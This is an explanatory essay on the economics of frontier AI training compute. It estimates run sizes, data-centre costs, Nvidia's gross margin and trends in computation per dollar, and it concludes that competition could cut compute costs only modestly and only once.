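# Can falling accelerator prices and competition from AMD and Intel ease the compute bottleneck in frontier AI training?

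## What is the compute bottleneck in training frontier models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months on a single calculation, called a training run. The computing power this uses is called "compute", and the compute bottleneck is the shortage of it. Developers want to do more training than their chips, money and electricity allow, and only a handful of companies can get enough of all three to train frontier models.

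The chips are accelerators, processors built to do many multiplications at once. Nvidia makes most of them, and people in the field still use its H100, released in 2022, as the standard unit for counting compute. AMD and Intel sell rival accelerators, while Google and Amazon design their own. Whether lower prices and more sellers would fix the shortage depends on what exactly is short, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

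### The arithmetic of a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) over and over across a huge body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, so engineers count it in FLOP: single arithmetic operations on fractional numbers. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the software works out the adjustment. Hence the usual rule:

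training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes just under 10^26 FLOP. Many current models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those active parameters count in this calculation.

Chip makers advertise a peak speed in FLOP per second. No real run reaches it, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware fails. The share of peak speed that a run does achieve is its utilisation. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of 500 large AI computing systems, assume 40 percent. The number of chips then follows:

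chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so at 40 percent utilization it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to do 10^26 operations, or about 70 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour, the unit in which cloud companies rent out computing. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs some 29,000 H100s.

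Utilisation matters as much as price in this formula. At 50 percent utilisation instead of 40, the same run needs about 23,000 chips. A rival accelerator with the H100's peak speed and a 20 percent lower price saves nothing if developers get only 32 percent utilisation with it, compared with 40 percent on the H100.

Analysts add up fleets of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The unit is convenient but imprecise. Chips run faster on shorter number formats (an H100 is roughly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16), so the total depends on which format the analyst compares. Pilz and colleagues use one convention in their projections and another elsewhere, and warn that the measure gives only a general sense of scale. The measure also doesn't account for utilisation.

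### One run and everything around it

For the leading companies, 29,000 chips is not many. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The example run would occupy less than 2 percent of them. Pilz and colleagues found similar spare capacity in individual machines. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

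OpenAI's total also has to cover research experiments and inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Chips serving customers aren't available for training, though revenue from those customers pays for the next training run. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI scaling*, demand for tokens in May 2026 appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Researchers run experiments to find out which ideas work before they commit to a large training run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If that is roughly right, doubling experiment compute with the same staff speeds up progress by about 37 percent.

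Some useful experiments need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training techniques found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly documented models. Among techniques that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Still, Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow this kind of progress dramatically, and that even a limit of eight H100s would have allowed some of the innovations. The sample cannot include unpublished techniques from closed laboratories, which may well have required more compute.

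It has also become harder to say what counts as training. After pre-training, post-training teaches the model to reason through problems, write code and behave as an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model's successful attempts. Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind policy staff in the second half of 2025, estimated that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Post-training then grew quickly because it improved models so much for the compute it used. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10 percent more compute to train than GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on, yet with longer thinking time it raised the score on a test of graduate-level science from 48 to 77 percent.

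The usual count of a model's training compute includes only these two stages. It omits the compute other models use to write artificial training text, which came to about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4. It also omits the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model for a smaller one to imitate. So a published FLOP figure is best read as the minimum that a developer starting from nothing would need.

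### How large frontier runs are

The example's figure of 10^26 operations is close to current practice at one leading company, Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates have usually been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed the same thing the same day, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

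The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. There, the commentator Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more compute. Nesov also lowered an earlier estimate for the mid-sized Opus 4 models, to perhaps 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. By the rule of six, those guesses imply about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits Kaplan's statement, but Nesov is an outsider and revised the guesses to fit it.

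The final training run is a small part of what a developer needs to stay at the frontier. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even at a hypothetical five dollars per GPU-hour, the example run would cost about $350 million, or 3.5 percent of that quarter's spending. A developer who could afford only that run would have no experiments to base it on and no way to serve the resulting model to many users.

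Pilz and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year. They attribute this to the leading company-owned machines becoming about three times faster each year and runs becoming about 1.4 times longer, which together give a factor of 4.2. Runs cannot keep lengthening at that pace for long, since the largest would last 16 months by 2030. If they stop lengthening, machine speed will have to increase more quickly to sustain the trend.

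Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, shows a similar growth rate in training compute for notable models of all kinds, about 4.3 times a year since 2010. Its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. That is over nine times the compute of the example run and would take roughly 270,000 H100s running for 100 days.

The rate of four to five times a year is well established up to early 2025 but is a plausible extrapolation after that. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, and Epoch AI warns that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Kaplan's remark is another reason for caution, at least about Claude.

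### Money, chips and power

A compute bottleneck can mean a shortage of chips, money or power. According to Pilz and colleagues, xAI's Colossus, the largest known system in March 2025, had 200,000 accelerators, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. At the same ratios, a system with the example run's 29,000 chips would need about $1 billion of hardware and 43 megawatts of power. The cost figure is rough, since the study's estimates can be off by a factor of three, and it excludes the building.

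Most organisations are limited by money. A university or a young company could rent the chips if it could pay for them, and each extra dollar on the hourly price of a chip adds about $70 million to the bill for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Cheaper accelerators help these organisations directly, though how much depends on the share of the bill that goes to accelerators and to Nvidia's margin.

Even a company with enough money may be unable to find enough chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI also names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of the tight supply and of a roughly 30 percent rise in GPU-hour prices in 2026.

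AI chip production is growing, but more slowly than the leading developers' demand for compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The leaders can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. In a scenario from Epoch AI, two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's AI compute quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples, and within five years they hold about 80 percent. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production, which depends on supplies of memory and packaging that rival chip designers share.

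Electricity and buildings equipped to use it are also in short supply. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and expected power to become the main constraint, ahead of chips and cost. Power shortages have not stopped the largest sites from growing so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, faster than the nine-month doubling that Pilz and colleagues found. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4.5.

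Easing one of these shortages need not ease the others. If the price of accelerators fell by half, a developer short of money could buy twice as many, if they were available. But if factories were already selling every chip they could make, supply would not grow, and buyers would bid the price back up or wait in a queue. A company whose data centre already draws all the power its grid connection allows would save money on its next purchase but could not train a larger model. It would need more computation per watt, which has improved by about a third each year in the leading systems.

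More chips don't add usable compute until they are installed in data centers. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes one or two quarters.

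## How much of the cost is accelerators, and how much is Nvidia's margin?

Two figures limit how much competition can lower a developer's computing bill. The first is accelerators' share of that bill, because a cut in their price lowers the bill only in proportion to that share. The second is Nvidia's gross margin, the part of the price left after the cost of making the product, because competition can push the price down only as far as the seller has profit to give up.

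### What training runs cost up to 2023

Much of what outsiders know about training costs comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), whose data end in 2023. It estimated costs for 41 models. Each was among the ten models that had used the most compute at the time of its release.

Hardware outlives the run, which makes the cost awkward to define. A developer that buys chips and trains on them for three months still owns the chips. Cottier and colleagues therefore charged each run only for the value its hardware lost while the run lasted, a figure they call the amortised cost. They assumed that chips lose value at the pace at which newer ones improve on them, so that a chip is worth about 72 percent of its price a year after purchase. For periods much shorter than a year, the rule comes to:

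amortised cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × years of use × 0.32

They then added the cost of electricity. For the run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s, the machines cost about $1 billion and lose nearly $90 million in value over 100 days (0.27 years). Supplying 43 megawatts of electricity adds about $9 million at average US industrial rates. By this method, the run costs a little under $100 million, which is about a tenth of the purchase price and less than a third of the $350 million rental bill.

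Real models show the same spread. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a hardware price of $800 million. Estimates based on rental prices averaged about twice the amortised costs, but they consider these too high for the largest developers, which own their machines or negotiate private rates. A company that already owns a large stock of hardware pays roughly the amortised cost, while a newcomer has to pay the rent or the purchase price.

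The amortised cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs calculated from rental prices grew at nearly the same rate. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, the factor was about three. Google had never sold those chips, so their cost had to be estimated.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which looks about right or perhaps a little high. The 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP that Our World in Data lists for GPT-6 Astra would cost roughly $900 million on H100s by the same method, and newer chips do the same work for less.

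Accelerators made up 44 percent of the amortised cost of a training run on average. The rest of the server made up 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent and electricity 9 percent. These shares are approximate. The split between chip and server is based on only three comparisons, in which an Nvidia server cost about 1.64 times as much as the eight GPUs inside it, and the network's share of the hardware cost is a fixed assumption. The study also leaves out the cost of the building that houses the hardware.

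For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), Cottier and colleagues also counted the cost of experiments and staff. Researchers and engineers, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost, computing hardware for 47 to 64 percent, and energy for 2 to 6 percent. Accelerators alone, without the other server parts and the network, made up roughly a quarter of the total.

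Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because Google made its own chips and so paid less for hardware than a company that had to buy them. The share was also high because Gemini Ultra's author list was long, with 941 people against 284 for GPT-4, which may have led the study to overstate the labour.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Current costs are better measured per data centre than per training run, because a leading developer's chips serve many experiments, training runs and customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives figures from May 2026 for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership, which is everything the owner spends to buy, house, power and run the equipment over its life.

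Epoch AI converts each one-time purchase into an annual payment so that it can be added to yearly expenses. The payments cover the purchase price and a return on the capital over the asset's working life. Each year's payment is 24 percent of the price for servers and networking, and 13 percent for buildings, which last longer. On this basis, the whole facility costs about $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for $5.1 billion of that, which corresponds to a purchase price of about $21 billion. They make up a larger share of the yearly cost than of the upfront cost because they need replacing sooner.

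Electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total, so its price has little effect on the cost of computing. The model's estimate is based on a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71 percent of their rated power on average, and a further 14 percent for cooling and other overheads.

The model's results depend more on how long the servers last than on any other assumption. With everything else held constant, if owners have to replace the servers after three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion, and servers account for about 70 percent of it. If the servers last seven years, the annual cost falls to about $7 billion, and their share falls to about 54 percent. Rapid progress in chips shortens the useful life of older ones, so it also makes the price of accelerators matter more.

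Other breakdowns give similar shares. In its database of frontier data centres, Epoch AI uses a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware and networking. If these costs are converted to annual payments in the same way, hardware would be about 73 percent of the total. An analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, summarised by Investing.com in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts mechanical and electrical equipment such as generators, transformers and cooling at close to a third of the initial spending, which leaves two-thirds at most for computers and the building shell.

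The servers in Epoch AI's cost model are Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 accelerators linked so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. But the cabinet also contains ordinary processors, switches, cabling and cooling, so accelerators are only part of its price. If the old ratio of 1.64 between server and chip prices still held, accelerators alone would be about 37 percent of the cost of the data centre. That ratio comes from a much simpler machine, so 37 percent is a rough lower figure to set beside the 60 percent.

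### What developers spend their compute money on

Anthropic's accounts show a compute bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI started from a higher level. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025.

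The price of computing decides whether a company in Anthropic's position makes money. Anthropic has had to publish more detail than its rivals because it plans to sell shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, about 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). In the third quarter, the share was closer to 59%. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but growth slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and the company moved from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term compute, equal to half of that quarter's compute bill.

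The best available breakdown of such spending is Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025. Of about $9.7 billion in total costs, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and training, $2.7 billion to inference, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. The figures come from projections that The Information obtained late that year and that Anthropic described as optimistic, so the true numbers may differ somewhat.

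At five dollars per GPU-hour, $4.1 billion would pay for almost twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP. Even if Anthropic did three or four runs of that size in a year, most of the research budget would be left for trials of new methods, failed runs, and the training of smaller models. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, based on evidence from GPT-3 and other models of that period. At the top of that range, a model whose final run cost $350 million would cost $1.4 billion to develop. A leading developer now spends much more than that, partly because it works on several models at once and on ideas for models it has not yet begun.

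A fall in the price of computing would therefore make experiments and inference cheaper, as well as the final training run. Computing of all kinds made up about 70 percent of Anthropic's costs in 2025, so a 30 percent fall in its price would have cut the company's total costs by about 21 percent.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their hardware, as Epoch AI notes, so the saving would go first to the data centre owners, who pay Nvidia.

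### Nvidia's margin

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent. For every $100 of sales, the products cost about $25 to make. Research, administration and other operating expenses cost another $8, and the remaining $67 was operating profit. Data-centre products brought in 93 percent of the revenue, so the company-wide margin is a fair guide to the margin on AI hardware.

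Nvidia's company-wide margin is a weaker guide to the margin on the accelerator alone, because Nvidia also sells switches, processors and complete racks, which may earn more or less than the chip does. Outside estimates of production costs help a little. To work out what Google's chips might cost to make, Cottier and colleagues estimated that a cluster of H100 servers cost Nvidia $8,665 per GPU to manufacture. Pilz and colleagues' estimate for Colossus is about $35,000 per accelerator, including servers and networking. Manufacturing would then be about a quarter of the price, which fits a margin near 75 percent. The match is closer than the data justify, because the Colossus figure is rough and includes other companies' profits.

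Component spending offers a rough check on Nvidia's margin for the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent roughly $53 billion in 2025 on the parts of their AI chips, including processors, memory, the packaging that joins them, and circuit boards. Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in about $51 billion in a single quarter that autumn. At that rate for a full year, the components for all four companies would have come to about 26 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Nvidia's own components to less. That revenue includes networking and other equipment that the component estimate leaves out, so the comparison can't give an exact margin for a Blackwell chip, but it makes one well above 70 percent easy to believe.

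Bernstein's breakdown of a data centre's costs is consistent with this. Servers account for more than half of the initial spending, but the foundries that make the processors receive only 3 to 4 percent of it, and the memory makers about the same, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion each per gigawatt.

Nvidia's margin would be 45 percent of the data centre's total cost if all the server spending went to Nvidia at a 75 percent margin, and about 27 percent if only the accelerators carried that margin. The true share is probably in between, because Nvidia supplies much of a modern rack besides the accelerators, but other companies supply some of the parts and assemble it.

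Nvidia's margin is about to fall, although not because of rivals. The company expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent for the following quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have also led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027. If prices are unchanged, a margin of 71.5 percent means that production costs have risen from $25 to $28.50 per $100 of sales.

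Buyers gain nothing from that kind of decline in margin. A falling margin helps developers only if the price falls too, and a company facing higher costs can raise its prices to protect its margin.

### The most that competition could save

Suppose that rivals force Nvidia to accept a gross margin of 50 percent. A system that costs $25 to make and sells for $100 has a margin of 75 percent. To earn 50 percent on the same system, Nvidia would have to sell it for $50. In general:

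new price ÷ old price = (1 − old margin) ÷ (1 − new margin)

A 25-point fall in the margin therefore halves the price. If servers are 60 percent of the cost of computing and nothing else changes, the total cost falls by 30 percent. The same money then buys about 1.43 times as much compute (1 ÷ 0.7).

That discount is large by the standards of most industries but modest compared with how fast AI compute is growing. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, the growth rate of Anthropic's spending, adds 43 percent in about three months. At 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of the total computing power of AI chips sold, the same gain takes under five months. Even if spending stayed flat, better chips would deliver it in about eleven months, assuming the computing speed a dollar buys improves by an estimated 49 percent a year.

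The inputs are uncertain, so it is worth seeing how far the answer moves when they change.

| Part of the cost that gets cheaper | Nvidia's margin before and after | Fall in total cost | Compute for the same money | Equivalent growth at fourfold a year | Equivalent chip progress at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only, 37% | 75% to 50% | 18.5% | 1.23 times | 2 months | 6 months |
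| Servers, 60% | 75% to 65% | 17% | 1.21 times | 2 months | 6 months |
| Servers, 60% | 71.5% to 50% | 26% | 1.35 times | 3 months | 9 months |
| Servers, 60% | 75% to 50% | 30% | 1.43 times | 3 months | 11 months |
| Servers and networking, 73% | 75% to 50% | 36.5% | 1.57 times | 4 months | 14 months |
| Servers, 60% | 75% to zero | 45% | 1.82 times | 5 months | 18 months |

The last row describes a company that sells accelerators at production cost, which leaves nothing to pay its engineers. No business could do this for long, and even then the saving would equal only five months of growth for a developer expanding as fast as Anthropic.

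The figure of 1.43 is best treated as an upper bound on the effect of a fall to a 50 percent margin, because most of the simplifications behind it make it too high. It could be higher if Nvidia, which also sells networking equipment, had to cut those prices too, as in the fifth row.

The calculation applies Nvidia's 75 percent margin to all server spending. But some of that money goes to companies that supply other parts or assemble the racks, and competition between accelerators doesn't affect their prices.

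It also assumes that Nvidia would cut its price. At a margin of 50 percent, with the same sales volume and operating expenses, Nvidia's operating profit per system would fall from $67 to about $17, a loss of three-quarters. A company would accept this only if it would otherwise lose a great many customers, and customers can leave only if someone else has enough chips to sell them. A rival with a good product but a small supply might sell every chip it has without lowering Nvidia's price.

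The owner of the data centre also has to pass the saving on. When computing is scarce, a cloud company that buys servers at half price can keep charging the old rent, because rents depend on what developers will pay for capacity and not directly on what the servers cost. Long contracts would delay the saving further. Anthropic's commitments to buy compute stood at $895.4 billion in its amended filing, as Rijo reports, or about 22 years of spending at the third-quarter rate. Where these agreements fix the price in advance, later cuts reach the developer only when it renegotiates or signs new ones.

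Suppliers could also take part of the saving. The calculation holds the $25 production cost constant, but a lower price would lead developers to order more accelerators, and each one needs memory, which already makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components. If memory makers raised their prices in response, they would capture some of the profit Nvidia lost, and developers would save less.

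Finally, to run 1.43 times the compute, an owner who had planned one gigawatt would need 1.43 gigawatts of power, along with the land, transformers and cooling to match, all at the old prices. Money may not be what limits the leading developers anyway. In a case study of Anthropic that Epoch AI published in August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in frontier compute.

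Even if all of this turned out in developers' favor, they would gain only once. Growth in spending and improvements in chips compound from year to year, but a margin that has already fallen to 50 percent leaves much less room for further price cuts. After that, the price can keep falling only if accelerators become cheaper to make. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would have 256 times its present compute after four years, or 366 times with the full price cut. The price cut would have let it reach 256 times about three months sooner.

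## How fast does the computation a dollar buys improve?

Computation gets cheaper mainly because each new accelerator is much faster than the last. The price of a single chip has mostly gone up. Analysts therefore track price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys:

price-performance = peak speed ÷ purchase price

In 2025, each dollar spent on an H100 bought about 38 billion operations a second at 16 bits. That is the chip's realistic peak, about 989 trillion operations a second, divided by $26,000, Epoch AI's estimate of what buyers paid. Nvidia's specification lists twice that peak, 1,979 trillion, but it assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips two of every four numbers because they are zero. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says nobody uses the shortcut.

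The price is the less certain of the two inputs. Epoch AI also gives a price of $34,000 for the H100 at its 2022 release, which would lower the result to 29 billion. Large buyers negotiate in private, and Nvidia seldom publishes a price for its best chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) leaves about a third of the chips it studied out of its price analysis for lack of reliable prices.

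### Progress up to 2021

For years, people in the field quoted the estimate that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) made for Epoch AI. They compared the speeds of 470 graphics processors (GPUs) on 32-bit numbers, using models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew about 33 percent a year. Earlier studies of GPUs had found doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

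Researchers had used 26 of the GPUs in the sample for machine learning, and for these the doubling time was shorter, at 2.1 years. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 3.1 years, so the difference could be due to chance. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that laboratories had started buying better GPUs, which would make progress look faster than it was. Their best estimate for all GPUs was 2.5 years.

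Most of those 470 products were never important for AI, and each counted equally however many people bought it.

### What buyers have got for their money since 2023

An August 2026 study by Epoch AI avoids this problem by weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The study covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the computing speed of all the chips sold and divided it by their total price in constant 2025 dollars.

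Chips differ in the number formats they handle best, so the study multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, both of which come to 1.58 × 10^16 bit-operations a second. At a price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations a second per dollar.

Across all chips sold, the figure rose from 5.6 × 10^11 at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the computation a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years.

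Computation per dollar grew unevenly. Until mid-2024 it rose only about 6 percent a year, because most of the money went to the H100, which was much faster than its predecessor, the A100, but also much more expensive. In 2023 the H100 gave buyers only about 28 percent more computation per dollar than the A100. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) calls the improvement poor because of the higher price. Some of the money also went to the H20, a version for the Chinese market that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. It offers about a third of the H100's computation per dollar.

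Then Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300. These chips went from a fifth of spending at the end of 2024 to almost four-fifths a year later, and average price-performance roughly doubled in a year. Once most buyers had switched, the average rose only 2 or 3 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The rate of 49 percent a year therefore averages a slow period and a fast one, and a developer's actual savings depend on when the next generation arrives in volume.

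| Chip | Computation per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Price used | Spending in the last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.65 (end of 2023) | Sale price | None listed |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | Sale price | $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | Sale price | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | Sale price | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | Procurement cost | $1.3 billion |
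| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | Procurement cost | $1.6 billion |

By these figures, Google's TPU v6e gives two and a half times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google and Amazon pay manufacturing partners to produce their chips, so Epoch AI uses what the chips cost those two companies, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit.

If Google sold the v6e at a 50 percent gross margin, the chip's score would fall to 2.9, still ahead of the GB300. At Nvidia's margin of about 75 percent, the score would be 1.5, making the v6e worse value than a GB200. Google itself has the cost advantage, but outside customers get only as much of it as Google chooses to pass on.

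### Where the gains come from

Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a similar gain: a thousandfold increase over about ten years in the speed of a single Nvidia GPU on inference (Merritt, *Heeding Huang's Law*). He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. Without sparsity, which hardly anyone uses, the gain is 500-fold.

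Better manufacturing accounted for only a factor of 2.5, even though Nvidia moved through several generations of factory technology in that decade, each of which fitted more transistors into the same area. This is surprising because smaller transistors had been the main source of progress for most of the history of computing.

The more powerful instructions run on matrix units, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 and calls tensor cores. An ordinary core multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each clock cycle. The first tensor cores multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers and added a third grid in a single cycle, which would take an ordinary core 64 cycles. A neural network's computation consists almost entirely of such multiplications, so designers can devote much of a chip's area to these units and leave out circuits that other software would need.

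A number format sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. A number can take 65,536 values with 16 bits, 256 with 8 bits and 16 with 4 bits. Neural networks can use quite coarse numbers, which need smaller circuits and less data movement. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, in a sample of accelerators, matrix units were on average about 8 times as fast at 16 bits, and about 13 times as fast at 8 bits, as the same chips' ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

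Packages have also grown. A single piece of silicon can be no larger than the area a lithography machine prints at once, and Nvidia's chips had nearly reached that limit. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining two pieces in one package that works as a single accelerator. This raises speed per accelerator more than speed per dollar, because two pieces cost more to make than one.

Number formats were the largest item on Dally's list, but further changes to them can add little more. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Dally expected further savings from simpler numbers, more sparsity and better memory circuits. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, can store a model's parameters as 3-bit codes, which the chip looks up in a table (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, 2026). But it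 still does the multiplication at 8 bits, so the codes save memory but don't speed up the arithmetic.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of annual improvement range from about 30 to 50 percent. Besides the two Epoch AI studies, the most useful estimates come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who examined 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, and Pilz and colleagues, who estimated the hardware cost of whole AI systems.

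| Hardware compared | Speed counted | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Leading AI systems, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 36% |
| Leading AI systems, 2019–2025 | Fastest format on each chip | 51% |
| AI chips sold, by spending, 2023–2025 | Speed × bits | 49% |

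Much of the spread comes from the choice of number format. Pilz and colleagues got 36 percent or 51 percent from the same set of machines, depending on whether they used a 16-bit format throughout or the fastest format each chip offered.

Nvidia's own rule of thumb, Huang's law, is an extreme case. In the 2024 version, Nvidia claims a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on a Blackwell chip. This compares 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations, using sparsity, on Blackwell. At 16 bits without sparsity, the gain would be about 130-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that number formats cannot keep shrinking, so a trend that includes gains from smaller formats is a poor guide to the future.

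Epoch AI's 2026 study multiplies speed by bits, which removes this effect for most chips because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The GB300 is an exception because Nvidia made it unusually fast at 4 bits. Nvidia's slides (2025) list a rack of 72 GB300s at 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second at 4 bits, labelled as inference, and 0.36 × 10^18 at 8 bits, labelled as training, so the rack is about three times as fast at 4 bits.

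The 200-fold gain over the P100 is based on the 4-bit speed. At 8 bits the gain would be about 130-fold, and the GB300 would give 1.5 times the H100's computation per dollar instead of 2.33 times. Refitting the trend in Epoch AI's quarterly figures with the 8-bit speed gives growth of about 40 percent a year. That is close to the 41 percent Del Sozzo and colleagues found at 16 bits, and not far from the 36 percent for whole systems. For training, 40 percent is probably a better guide than 49, at least while developers do most of it at 8 bits or more.

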